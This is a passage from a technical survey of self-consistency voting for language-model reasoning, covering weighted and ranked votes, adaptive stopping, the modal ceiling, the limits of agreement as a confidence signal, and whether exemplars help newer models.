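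In these tests, voting among only the most confident paths did not consistently improve on a plain vote. On the MATH problems, the plain vote scored 92.0% and coverage was 92.5%, which left almost no room for improvement. There was more room on GSM8K, where the plain vote scored 91.0% and coverage was 98.0%, but filtering by confidence scored anywhere from 87.7% to 93.3%. Abandoning paths early was no better than sampling fewer paths.

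Larger models can have the same problem. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues, 2026) compared several signals on five reasoning models and four hard benchmarks. The confidence of the last tokens favored the right path 72.8% of the time with GPT-OSS-120B on HMMT, but it favored the wrong path on all four benchmarks with Ministral3-14B.

Their own signal is whether an answer survives a second attempt. The program cuts each path after three-quarters of its tokens and has the model finish it again. An answer that appears both times gets a weight of 1, and one that appears only once gets as little as 1/8. With GPT-OSS-120B on a set of science olympiad problems, right answers reappeared 66.0% of the time and wrong ones 22.3%. If r_C and r_W are these two rates and only two answers are possible, the right answer wins in the long run when its share of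 the original paths is above

r_W / (r_C + r_W)

Here that is about 25%, compared with 50% for a plain vote. Even with the tokens spent on second attempts included, Iwase and colleagues' weighted vote typically needed about a fifth as many tokens to achieve nearly all of the plain vote's eventual gain.

### Ranked and delegated votes

A path normally names one answer, even if the model considered another almost as likely. Wang, Wang and Huang (2025), in *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models*, have each path rank several answers, as voters do in some elections. They tested three ways to count the ballots:

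- Instant runoff removes the answer with the fewest first choices and passes those ballots to their next choice, until one answer has more than half.
- A Borda count gives m points for first place among m answers, m − 1 for second place, and so on.
- Mean reciprocal rank gives 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and 1/3 for third, and takes the average.

In one of the paper's examples, three ballots rank the answers a, b, c; two rank them b, c, a; and three rank them c, a, b. The paper works out the runoff, and the other rows are calculated from the formulas.

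| Rule | a | b | c | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choices only | 3 | 2 | 3 | Tie |
| Instant runoff, after b drops out | 3 | – | 5 | c |
| Borda count | 17 | 15 | 16 | a |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.646 | 0.563 | 0.625 | a |

The rules can produce different winners from the same ballots, so ranking doesn't identify a single overall favorite. In practice, the rules performed similarly. With eight paths per question, mean reciprocal rank raised the average score across six tests from 62.5% to 65.8% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and from 60.1% to 65.1% for a Qwen model of the same size.

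Some of these gains may come from the exemplars rather than the counting rule. To get ranked answers, Wang, Wang and Huang used exemplars that discuss every option, which could improve the reasoning. A plain vote over the top-ranked choices would separate the two effects. The new exemplars take little human work, since a person writes one as a template and a language model writes more, with minimal checking.

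In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (Sakai, Song and Larson, 2026), uncertain voters pass on part of their vote. The program divides 128 paths into 16 groups of eight, and each group backs its own most frequent answer. If Hⱼ is the normalized entropy of the answers in group j, the group keeps a share of its vote equal to

αⱼ = 1 − Hⱼ

It passes the rest to groups whose written reasoning is similar, in proportion to the similarity. These groups do the same until every vote has reached an answer. A group whose eight paths agree keeps its whole vote.

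On the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, delegation raised the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, from 40.7% to 42.2%. With so many questions, the gain is too large to be chance, but the comparison gave delegation an advantage because the baseline was a vote among the 16 groups, not all 128 paths, and Sakai and colleagues counted its ties as wrong. Some of the 1.5-point gain may therefore come from breaking ties.

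### A test of 280 combinations

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found no benefit from weighting in a much broader test. It tried seven weights on eight models and five benchmarks, for a total of 280 combinations. Six of the weights were signals taken from the model's own output, such as token probability, path length and the number of hedging words, and the seventh combined all six. Five combinations beat the plain vote at the 5% significance level, fewer than the 14 or so expected by chance, and none did after a correction for the number of tests.

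Weighted and plain votes chose the same answer in 98.5% of the 65,576 decisions, so the weights rarely matter. The 1,010 disagreements averaged fewer than four per combination, which makes the test weak at detecting small gains. Even if the weighted vote had won every disagreement, a combination would have needed at least 13 of them to pass the correction. One of the weights was agreement, which cannot change the result because it never favors an answer with fewer votes.

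The average gains were about 0.15 points on 500 MATH problems and 0.6 points on 90 AIME problems. CISC's gain was also small, at roughly one point, but Taubenfeld and colleagues could detect it more easily because they had about 17,000 questions, compared with Althoubi's 1,171. The two results are therefore closer than "no improvement" and "46% fewer samples" suggest.

Althoubi did not test filtering and used only eight paths per question, so keeping the best 10% would have left just one. The results are therefore little evidence for or against DeepConf's largest gains. But the small number of paths doesn't explain why the results differ from CISC's, because CISC gained more with five paths than with ten.

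The choice of models is a better explanation. CISC's experiments used models that were not trained to reason at length, while half the models in the larger test were. Those reasoning models got about 95% of the MATH problems right with one path, so a better vote could correct few errors. Turning on thinking can also reverse what a signal predicts. For Qwen3-8B, a higher probability on the answer token predicted a right answer with thinking turned off, but a wrong one with it turned on.

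For such models, the evidence favors an unweighted vote unless one uses extra computation to obtain a new signal. Finishing each path a second time gives information that the original eight paths do not contain, but Althoubi did not test this method.

### Stopping when the leader is clear

If the first few paths all agree, drawing 40 is usually a waste. Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Sample Step by Step*, proposed Adaptive-Consistency, which decides after every path whether to draw another:

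1. Sample a path and add its answer to the count.
2. Let v₁ be the votes for the leading answer and v₂ the votes for the next one.
3. Calculate the probability that the leader really is the more likely of the two.
4. Stop if this probability is above 0.95 or if there are already 40 paths. Otherwise, return to step 1.

Before any votes, the rule treats every split between the two answers as equally plausible. Let p be the leader's true share of the votes that go to either of them. The probability in step 3 is then

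P(p > ½) = ∫ from ½ to 1 of p^v₁ (1 − p)^v₂ dp ÷ ∫ from 0 to 1 of p^v₁ (1 − p)^v₂ dp

Suppose that the second path for the bicycle question gives 40 and all the others give 25.

| Paths so far | Votes for 25 and 40 | Probability that the leader is ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–0 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1–1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 2–1 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 3–1 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 4–1 | 0.89 |
| 6 | 5–1 | 0.94 |
| 7 | 6–1 | 0.96 |

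The program stops after seven paths and does not sample the other 33. If the first four had all agreed, the probability would have reached 0.97 and the program would have stopped there.

Across 17 datasets and three models, the rule reduced the number of samples by a factor of 3.3 on average and lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 10 paths instead of 40, while the weaker Vicuna-13B averaged 21.7 because its answers agreed less. The rule saves computation but not necessarily time, since a program can draw 40 paths in parallel but has to wait for each answer before applying the rule.

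The threshold of 0.95 doesn't guarantee that the program finds the mode 95% of the time, because checking after each path gives a wrong answer many chances to reach the threshold by luck. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan addressed this problem in 2025 with a stopping rule called the Martingale Majority Certificate. Statisticians use martingales for such rules because these can control the error rate however often one checks. As Sakai and colleagues describe it, the 2025 work also limits how often a vote with a finite number of samples can fail to find the mode.

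Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2026), in *Best-of-∞*, allow for answers that have not appeared yet. Their rule calculates the probability P that the current leader is the true mode, and reserves a small probability for unseen answers. If s different answers have appeared so far, sampling stops when the Bayes factor, a measure of the strength of the evidence, reaches a chosen threshold:

BF ≈ s × P / (1 − P)

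With GPT-OSS-20B on 500 MATH problems, sampling three paths per problem on average matched the accuracy of always sampling ten, and sampling about ten on average matched always sampling 100. The same paper also combines votes from several models, with weights chosen to maximize accuracy. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a model that scored 90.0% and one that scored 73.0% reached 93.3% together, one more right answer than the better model got alone.

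*Optimal Self-Consistency for Efficient Reasoning with Large Language Models*, by Feng, Alonso and colleagues, introduces Blend-ASC, which also varies the number of samples by question and needs no tuning. According to a plain-language summary of the paper, the method fits any budget the user sets, and using more attempts on difficult questions makes better use of a limited budget. Blend-ASC needed 6.8 times fewer samples on average than fixed and adaptive baselines. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 3.3 for Adaptive-Consistency, which was compared only with a fixed number of samples.

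Stopping early aims to match the result of a longer vote, so it saves the most samples where that vote settles quickly. Iwase and colleagues found that Adaptive-Consistency clearly beat their weighted vote in only two of twelve comparisons, both with models that were already nearly as accurate with one path as with a full vote. In two others, it never came within 1% of the full vote's gain. They suggest combining the two methods, since their weighted vote changes the weights and Adaptive-Consistency decides when to stop.

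### Answers that do not match

A correct answer can lose the vote when it appears in different forms. If three paths end in 0.5, 1/2 and 50%, and two end in 0.4, a program that compares the text returns 0.4. For mathematics, the usual solution is to convert every answer to a standard form before counting, with rules like those used to grade the MATH benchmark.

Some paths have no usable answer. In Althoubi's tests, Gemma 3 12B gave a calculated value instead of an option letter in 7% of its responses on GPQA Diamond. Before such replies were removed, one model appeared to give 20 different answers on a test with four options. Komiyama and colleagues drop unreadable answers before the vote, which helps some weaker models.

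Computer programs that do the same thing almost never match as text, so Aggarwal and colleagues ran them on test inputs and counted two programs as the same answer if all their outputs matched. This can split the vote among too many answers, so they also tried applying the stopping rule to each test input separately and combining the results.

For names and short phrases, a program can group answers by meaning, for example by using a model to judge whether two answers imply each other, and then count the votes for each group. Correct grouping doesn't always help the right answer. Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*, asked a model 99 times who wrote the novel *Intensity*. "Stephen King" got 47 votes, the correct "Dean Koontz" got 42, and "Steven King" got one. Merging the two spellings widens the wrong answer's lead from five votes to six.

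Longer texts, such as summaries, may have no final answer to extract and count. For these, Universal Self-Consistency, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2023, prompts the language model to choose the most coherent candidate, according to Sakai and colleagues. The answers don't have to match, but the model has to process all the candidates, and its choice can't be checked by counting, as a majority vote can.

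Marina and colleagues train a small ranking program to make the choice. Their method, RISC, scores each answer y using the question x and the whole set of candidates C:

ŷ = argmax f(x, y | C), over all y in C

If f is only the number of votes, this is ordinary self-consistency. RISC also uses the answer's length, its similarity in meaning to the other answers, and whether the paths that reach it stay on topic and pass through similar steps. It learns from questions with known answers how to combine these features.

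On PopQA, a test of facts about people and things, RISC with 18 paths from Llama 3.1 8B beat a plain vote with 99 paths. It also did better on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts, but on MATH problems it was competitive with the other methods. Much of the benefit may come from recognizing related or badly formed text answers, which would help less on MATH because mathematical answers are easier to standardize.

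A ranking program can only pick one of the candidates. Developers can also train a language model to read all the paths and write its own final answer, combining correct steps from different paths. Such a model could be right even when every candidate is wrong, which is impossible for a vote, but it could also reject a correct answer that most of the paths had reached.

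## When more votes make the answer worse (2024 to 2026)

In 2022, Wang and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the number of sampled paths and that agreement was higher on questions the model got right. These findings have since become general rules that more samples help and that high agreement signals a correct answer, but both rules depend on the model's most likely answer being right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (June 2026) still states that accuracy improves "monotonically with N", the number of samples.

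### The limit on voting

As the number of samples for a question grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches p(a), the probability that a sampled path ends in the answer a. The vote therefore settles on the mode. If the mode is right, the vote's accuracy on that question approaches 100%, and if the mode is wrong, it approaches 0%. Over a whole test, this gives

accuracy with unlimited samples = share of questions whose mode is correct

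Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) proved in *Inference Scaling Laws* that the vote's accuracy converges to a limit that depends only on the model's probabilities for its answers. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, call this limit the modal ceiling.

The right answer can win the vote even if well under half of the samples are expected to give it. Suppose each sample has a 30% chance of being right. With enough samples, the right answer wins if seven wrong answers have a 10% chance each, but loses if one wrong answer has a 40% chance. Single-sample accuracy is 30% in both cases, so it doesn't show whether voting will help.

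*Which Answers Agree?* (Gui, Chen and Shen, 2026) gives an example with a fixed set of 20 responses, eight of them correct. If a program draws nine at random and takes a vote, the correct answer wins 20.5% of the time when the 12 wrong responses all agree, and 97.8% of the time when they all differ.

Weighting the votes can change the limit, which more samples alone can't do. The winner is then the answer with the largest product of probability and average weight. If a verifier gives an average weight of 0.8 to paths that reach the right answer and 0.5 to paths that reach the wrong one, a right answer with probability 0.3 scores 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 and beats a wrong answer with probability 0.4, which scores 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. Wu and colleagues prove that weighting raises the limit if correct solutions get higher weights on average.

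The number of samples needed to approach the limit depends mainly on γ, the mode's lead over the next answer. In the example with seven wrong answers at 0.1, γ is 0.2, and the general guarantee from *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* requires 248 samples to find the mode 95% of the time. A closer calculation for these probabilities shows that about 60 are enough, so the guarantee is a poor estimate of how many samples a real vote needs.

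A very small lead, however, requires many samples. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) proves that when the most likely answer leads by γ, a vote with fewer than about 1/γ² samples can still have a substantial chance of missing it. If two answers have probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, it takes roughly 6,800 samples to find the more likely one 95% of the time. The proof also assumes that the most likely answer is correct, so it covers only the questions on which voting eventually works.

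### Accuracy that rises and then falls

A test usually contains some questions where the model's most likely answer is right and others where it is wrong. Suppose all questions have two options, and a single sample is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 40% of the time on the other half.

| Votes | Easier half | Harder half | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 40.0% | 65.0% |
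| 3 | 97.2% | 35.2% | 66.2% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 31.7% | 65.4% |
| 11 | 100.0% | 24.7% | 62.3% |
| No limit | 100% | 0% | 50.0% |

Accuracy rises from one vote to three, but falls at five, and with enough votes it drops far below that of a single sample.

The reason is that the two halves change at different speeds. Adding two votes to an odd number of votes can change the winner only if the current winner leads by one and both new votes go the other way. If p is the chance that one sample is right, going from 2k − 1 votes to 2k + 1 changes the accuracy on a question by

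C × [p(1 − p)]ᵏ × (2p − 1)

where C is the number of ways to choose k of the first 2k − 1 votes. Going from one vote to three adds 7.2 points on the easier half and costs 4.8 on the harder half. Going from three to five adds only 1.9 points and costs 3.5, because the easier questions are already nearly all right. The harder ones still have a lot to lose.

Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, use the same comparison to find the best number of votes. Let α be the share of easier questions, and p₁ and p₂ the chances that one sample is right on an easier and a harder question. For cases like this one, where accuracy rises and then falls, their formula is

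K* = 2 × log[α(2p₁ − 1) / ((1 − α)(1 − 2p₂))] / log[p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁))]

Here it gives 2.8, so the best odd number is three. Accuracy can also fall first and then rise. If the two halves have chances of 0.6 and 0.1, accuracy drops from 35.0% with one vote to 33.8% with three, then climbs toward 50% as more votes are added. A quick trial with three samples can therefore overstate or understate the benefit of using more.

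Chen and colleagues tested this with GPT-3.5 on multiple-choice questions, including high-school physics from MMLU. The physics scores rose with the first few votes and then fell. When the researchers separated the questions by difficulty, more votes kept raising accuracy on the easy ones and lowering it on the hard ones, as the theory predicts. When they had the model discard answers it judged wrong before the vote, accuracy on the physics questions fell at first and then rose as they added votes. These tests all had few possible answers, so a wrong answer could become the most common one more easily than on a test like GSM8K.

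Newer models show signs of the same pattern. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 gained 12 points from a vote over five samples but only 8 from a vote over 20. Gemini's gain fell from 5 points to 2 and DeepSeek's from 1 to 0, while Claude Opus 4.5 lost 3.7 points with either number of samples. This is weak evidence of a decline after five samples. Even the 12-point gain has a p-value of 0.031, which suggests a small test, so differences of three or four points could easily be chance.

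How fast accuracy approaches its limit also depends on the mix of questions. On any one question, the chance of missing the mode shrinks exponentially with the number of samples. Across a dataset, however, Feng and colleagues show that the error of self-consistency shrinks much more slowly, following power-law patterns. One possible cause is questions with two almost equally likely answers. A vote over m samples can reliably identify the likelier answer only if its lead in probability is larger than about 1/√m. If the leads are spread evenly down to zero, the share of questions that the vote can't reliably decide shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, so halving it takes four times as many samples.

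### Right answers that the vote does not return

Coverage, the share of questions for which at least one sample is right, has no such limit. If a single sample is right with probability p, at least one of m samples is right with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ. A model that finds the right answer 2% of the time has an 87% chance of producing it at least once in 100 attempts, but an answer with two votes out of 100 will rarely win.

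Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, found that coverage kept growing as they increased the number of samples by four orders of magnitude. Majority voting and selection by a reward model, a model trained to score answers, both leveled off at several hundred samples. Bay and Yearick analyzed the samples released with this work, along with another public set of answers to 500 MATH problems.

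| Test and model | Samples per problem | One sample | Vote | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | 10,000 | 77% | 87% | 100% |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 70B | 10,000 | 93% | 97% | 100% |
| MATH, Llama 3.2 1B | 256 | 27% | 45% | 88% |

On the MATH problems, the vote's accuracy reached 45% by about 64 samples and then hardly changed, while coverage continued to rise. More than half of the small Llama model's samples were correct on only 20% of the problems. More than half of the vote's correct answers therefore came from problems on which most samples were wrong but the errors were scattered.

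Bay and Yearick also checked whether the vote was stuck because of unlucky batches of samples. The model's success rate on each problem was almost the same across five separate batches of 256 samples. The limit came from the model's probabilities, so drawing a new batch would not have helped.

They describe the gap between coverage and voting as the problems a model can solve but whose right answer it can't pick out. This probably overstates what the model can do, because coverage also counts lucky answers. With 10,000 attempts at a GSM8K problem, a faulty chain may well end in the right number at least once. Luck matters much more in multiple-choice questions, where blind guessing among four options would almost certainly hit the right one within 64 attempts. Coverage is most meaningful where a program can check the entire solution, as with a formal proof. A perfect verifier could then raise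 accuracy to the level of coverage.

For users without a verifier, Bay and Yearick recommend stopping after a few dozen samples. They suggest judging the number by how many answers the model effectively chooses among:

effective number of answers = 1 / Σₐ p(a)²

The effective number of answers is 4 if four answers are equally likely and 1 if the model always gives the same answer. On the MATH problems, the median was about 13. The measure is a reasonable guide to how widely the samples spread, but it doesn't determine how many samples a vote needs to settle. Two answers with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 have an effective number of about 2, yet it takes thousands of samples to tell reliably which is more likely.

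Extra samples also add little to the precision of a benchmark score. Attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together because they share its difficulty. If ρ is the correlation between two attempts at the same problem, n attempts at it are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

attempts at different problems for estimating average accuracy. Bay and Yearick measured a ρ of 0.47 for Llama 3 8B on GSM8K. Ten thousand attempts at one problem are then about as informative as one attempt at each of two problems. When a test has only 30 questions, as some competition tests do, sampling each of them hundreds of times leaves most of the uncertainty in place.

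### How often voting harms a question

A small rise in total accuracy can hide many losses on individual questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured these losses on all 198 questions of GPQA Diamond with two small models that had no special training in long reasoning. Each model answered every question at least 64 times at a temperature of 0.7. Bahuguna counted a question as harmed if a 64-sample vote had lower expected accuracy than one randomly chosen sample.

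| | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions harmed by voting | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| Accuracy with one sample | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Accuracy with a vote over 64 | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Largest loss on a question | 47 points | 46 points |
| Largest gain on a question | 66 points | 70 points |

Voting lowered accuracy on most questions but still raised the total score, because the typical gain was larger than the typical loss. In a hypothetical set of ten questions, a single sample is right 15% of the time on six of them, and voting reduces this to almost zero. On the other four, a single sample is right 65% of the time, and voting raises this to almost 100%. Voting harms 60% of the questions, but total accuracy rises from 35% to about 40%. A question counts as harmed even if the model usually got it wrong and had little accuracy to lose.

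The share of harmed questions mostly reflects how often the vote is wrong, so it would be much lower on an easier test. With many samples, almost every question where the model's most common answer is wrong counts as harmed, unless the model never gives the right one. The vote was wrong on 63% of the questions for Qwen and 69% for Llama, only slightly more than the shares Bahuguna counts as harmed. Llama's results are also weaker evidence than Qwen's, because its accuracy with one sample, 27.3%, is barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

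How much voting hurts also depends on the baseline. Bahuguna compares the vote with one randomly sampled answer, which is sometimes right by luck on a question the model usually gets wrong. Greedy decoding gives one fixed answer per question, and if that answer is already wrong, a wrong vote doesn't lower accuracy.

But the results do show that voting doesn't reliably improve accuracy on hard tests. Bahuguna used 47 of the questions to form hypotheses and set the other 151 aside to test them. On those 151, Qwen scored 31.8% both with one sample and with 64 votes. The questions varied widely in difficulty, as Chen and colleagues' explanation requires, but gains on some questions roughly canceled losses on others.

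If a program could tell which questions to vote on, it could keep the gains and avoid the losses. Bahuguna estimates that Qwen would score 48.6% if the number of samples were chosen perfectly for each question, although this is a few points too high because the same samples were used to make the choice and to score it. A practical rule based on agreement drew eight samples, returned the leading answer if at least 75% of them agreed on it, and otherwise took the full vote. With this rule, Qwen scored 36.8% and Llama 31.2%, compared with 36.9% and 31.3% with the full vote on every question.

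The stopping rule used about a third fewer samples, as expected, but it could hardly have improved accuracy, because an eight-sample vote and a 64-sample vote tend toward the same most common answer. When that answer is wrong, a program has to return a less common one to be right, and agreement among the samples doesn't indicate which one.

Qwen's confidence in its final letter didn't help to pick out the right answer either. Even in samples that reached a different answer from the leading one, the median odds for the chosen option over the next one were more than 700 million to one when the model named it. The earlier reasoning had apparently already settled the answer, so almost no uncertainty remained by the final letter.

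Bahuguna also tried to estimate the best number of votes from a few samples, following Chen and colleagues. At first, this method appeared to beat a simple baseline with both four and eight samples. Bahuguna withdrew that conclusion in a later version of the paper, because the method beat the baseline for only 8 of 20 random seeds with four samples and 14 of 20 with eight. The theory explains why a best number can exist, but finding it for a new test is still difficult.

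### Agreement as a sign of correctness

The same limit undermines agreement as a measure of confidence. With enough samples, agreement approaches the probability the model gives its most likely answer, whether or not that answer is correct. Right answers can still have higher agreement on average, as they did in 2022, because a model is often more consistent on questions it can solve. Agreement becomes less useful the more often the model also repeats its mistakes.

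Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied cases in which a model gives the same wrong answer in sample after sample. These errors stayed as frequent or became more frequent as models grew larger. Four common types of error detection, including methods that don't rely on agreement, all had trouble catching them. Tan and colleagues had more success when they added information from a second model.

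In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) measured how well agreement predicts a correct vote, using 265,000 samples from three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course collected the samples, drawing 50 at a time, at a temperature of 1, for questions from GPQA Diamond and AIME. The table shows the GPQA results. Only the third row used a chain-of-thought prompt.

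| Model | Average agreement | Vote correct | Cases with at least 80% agreement | Vote wrong in those cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 76% | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 52% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, chain of thought | 79% | 58% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 48% | 77% | 48% |

GPT-4.1 agreed with itself most often but was no more accurate than the mini model. When at least 80% of its samples agreed, the vote was still wrong 48% of the time. High agreement was somewhat informative, since these figures imply that the vote was right in 52% of high-agreement cases but only about 35% of the others. For the mini model, the gap was larger, at roughly 64% and 32%.

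Across all models and both tests, the rank correlation between agreement and a correct vote ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. It was higher on AIME than on GPQA for every model and prompt, as expected from the answer formats.

The 48% figure may not carry over to ordinary self-consistency. Ding tested a chain-of-thought prompt only on the mini model, where it raised accuracy and reduced the share of confident mistakes. If GPT-4.1 often answered without writing out steps, its samples had little room to differ, and high agreement would be weaker evidence that an answer was right. The participants also wrote their own prompts, so the amount of reasoning probably varied. Ding repeated the comparison with one fixed prompt on 48 questions, again without asking for a chain of thought. GPT-4.1's samples still agreed more than the mini model's, at 89% and 82%,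 while voting was right 48% of the time for both models.

People also often confuse the share of errors that have high agreement with the share of high-agreement answers that are wrong. In tests that Bahuguna cites, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered about nine in ten financial questions correctly, and 60% of their errors had at least 80% agreement across rewordings of the question. These high-agreement errors make up only about 6% of all answers. If most of the right answers also had high agreement, an answer with high agreement was still right about nine times out of ten. Checking agreement can therefore be a poor way to catch errors even when most answers with high agreement are correct.

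Bahuguna's results for small models are less clear. When at least 75% of the samples agreed, Qwen's most common answer was right on 52.5% of questions, compared with 33.9% when less than half agreed. For Llama, the figures were 28.6% and 30.4%, and Bahuguna treats the lower accuracy at high agreement as an unexplained failure. But Llama's high-agreement group has only 35 questions, so the difference amounts to less than one question. The data are consistent with agreement being unrelated to accuracy for Llama, but they don't show that higher agreement made a correct answer less likely.

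Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested whether samples agree on a wrong answer because the model has a fixed tendency to give that answer to the question. This is a simpler explanation than the samples somehow influencing one another. For sets of samples in which a wrong answer had won, they used other sets for the same question to estimate how likely the model was to give each answer. They then simulated independent votes with those probabilities and compared the resulting agreement with the real agreement.

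In Ding's GPT-4.1 data, fixed preferences reproduced 81 to 93% of the agreement on GPQA and 59 to 78% on AIME. In new samples that the researchers collected from five openly released models, using the same prompt and settings throughout, fixed preferences reproduced essentially all the agreement on both tests.

Zhang and colleagues present this as a contrast between GPT-4.1 and open models, but acknowledge that the two sets of data were also collected differently. The difference in prompts is the more likely reason. Samples drawn separately with the same prompt and settings don't affect one another, so a method that estimates the preferences correctly should reproduce nearly all their agreement. In Ding's data, different participants used different prompts, and each prompt could shift the model toward a different wrong answer. When Zhang and colleagues let the preferences vary between sets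 of samples, that variation more than accounted for the missing agreement on AIME.

When two participants had sampled the same question from GPT-4.1 mini, the winning answer differed between their two sets 40% of the time on GPQA and 82% on AIME. On GPQA, it differed 17% of the time even when at least 98% of the samples in a set had agreed. Random variation in sampling can't explain that, because if a model gives one answer 98% of the time, that answer would almost always win again in another 50 samples. When nearly all the samples agree, the model will probably repeat its answer to the same prompt, but it may give another answer if the prompt is worded differently.

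Using several models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Ding ran a smaller check with three Claude models and found that the two smaller models chose the same wrong answers as GPT models more often than chance. Agreement between models from different companies can therefore come from shared mistakes.

On multiple-choice tests, the order of the options can also make samples agree. Ding shuffled the options and found that part of the apparent confidence on GPQA came from the positions of the options. Suppose a model recognizes the right answer in 40% of its samples and picks the first option in the other 60%. If a wrong answer is first in every prompt, it wins 60% to 40%, and more samples make that result more certain. If the program shuffles the options before each sample, those first-option picks spread evenly over the four answers. The right answer then gets 40% + 15% = 55% of the votes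 and each wrong one gets 15%.

Shuffling the options works here because it changes the model's most likely answer, which sampling the same prompt again can't do. It helps only if the model picks the wrong answer because of its position, not its content. Bahuguna kept each question's options in the same order across samples, so their position may have caused some of the harm from voting in that experiment.

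## Newer models that no longer need the examples (2024 to 2026)

Base models such as PaLM needed something in the prompt to make them write out steps before answering. By 2024, most people were using instruction-tuned models, which developers train further on requests paired with suitable responses. These models often write out their steps after a one-line instruction or none at all, so researchers tested whether examples in the prompt still help.

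### School mathematics without exemplars

Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, ran open instruction-tuned models on the complete GSM8K and MATH test sets with greedy decoding. The models included Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion parameters), Llama 3 (1 to 70 billion), two sizes of Gemma 2, and Ministral 8B. Every prompt, with or without exemplars, included instructions to reason step by step and put the final answer in a typeset box, so the comparison tests only the effect of the exemplars.

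Cheng and colleagues found that a prompt without exemplars did best on GSM8K when the grading program read the boxed answer. The standard eight exemplars from 2022 had scored higher than that prompt at first because of how responses were graded. Common evaluation tools for GSM8K take the last number in a response as the answer. If a model boxes the correct $18 for Janet's eggs and then adds that she sells nine eggs a day, such a tool reads 9 and marks the response wrong. Exemplars prevent many of these errors because each one ends with its answer, and models copy that ending.

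That comparison favored the zero-shot prompt because the team corrected only its scores. In another test, Cheng and colleagues masked the exemplars in stages, replacing the questions with "xxx", then the reasoning as well, and finally the closing phrase "So the answer is". Accuracy fell at each stage, and with everything masked it returned to the uncorrected zero-shot level. The closing phrase alone still helped, which supports their view that exemplars mainly set the answer format. But they scored this test with the old program, which doesn't distinguish badly formatted answers from wrong ones, so the earlier drops could also reflect worse reasoning.

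The later experiments are better evidence because they use the corrected scoring for every prompt. Cheng and colleagues tried five published methods of selecting exemplars, along with random choice and simple similarity. With eight exemplars, most combinations of method and model did no better than the zero-shot prompt. Choosing the solutions with the most steps, one of the methods tested, had clearly helped the GPT-3 models of 2022. With four or six exemplars, it now beat the zero-shot prompt by about 0.2 points on two models, or two to three questions out of 1,319. On MATH, nearly every set of exemplars lowered accuracy.

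To test whether the exemplars were too easy for these models, the team replaced them with solutions from two stronger models, Qwen2.5-Max and the reasoning-trained DeepSeek-R1. These generally worked better than the standard eight, and six solutions from Qwen2.5-Max raised the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 above its zero-shot score on MATH. In most other cases the zero-shot prompt was still at least as good, and it gave the models far less text to process. The solutions from DeepSeek-R1 also did not lead the models to check their own work as DeepSeek-R1 does.

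Replacing half the words in the examples with "XXX" changed accuracy little in most settings, and the 72-billion-parameter model sometimes did slightly better with the damaged text. Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models largely ignore the examples. They also show that Qwen2.5 7B gives the examples little attention weight. Attention weights determine how much a transformer draws on each earlier token, but they are only a rough guide to influence because a small weight can still change the next token.

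The team's error counts fit poorly with the word "ignore". On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B got 91 questions wrong under both prompts, 92 only without exemplars, and 91 only with eight. Adding exemplars thus changed whether the answer was right on 183 questions, even though the total number of errors differed by only one. Any change to a prompt can make greedy decoding produce different reasoning, so this isn't evidence that the model learned from the exemplars. It does suggest that they affected the reasoning, and hurt about as often as they helped.

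Exemplars still clearly helped Llama 3.2 1B and two models from 2023, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 7B, but not Qwen2.5 1.5B or Llama 3.2 3B. A 2024 model with 1.5 billion parameters did not need exemplars that a 2023 model with 7 billion still needed, so training must matter more here than size. Cheng and colleagues suspect that developers have since trained their models on large numbers of written-out solutions. Both tests are also old and public, so some of the newer models may have been trained on very similar questions, which would make exemplars less useful.

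### Exemplars and reasoning-trained models

Examples in the prompt can worsen the performance of models trained to reason at length. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek lists sensitivity to prompts among the model's limitations. Few-shot prompts consistently lowered its performance, and DeepSeek recommends describing the problem directly and stating the required output format.

Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024) found the same with OpenAI's o1-preview in *From Medprompt to o1*. Medprompt, a method for GPT-4, retrieved similar medical questions, used chains of thought that GPT-4 had written for them as exemplars, and took a vote while shuffling the answer options. With Medprompt, GPT-4 scored about 90% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of US medical licensing exams. o1-preview scored about 96% without it, and adding exemplars lowered its accuracy. That drop is the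 measure of the harm done by exemplars, since the six-point difference compares two different models.

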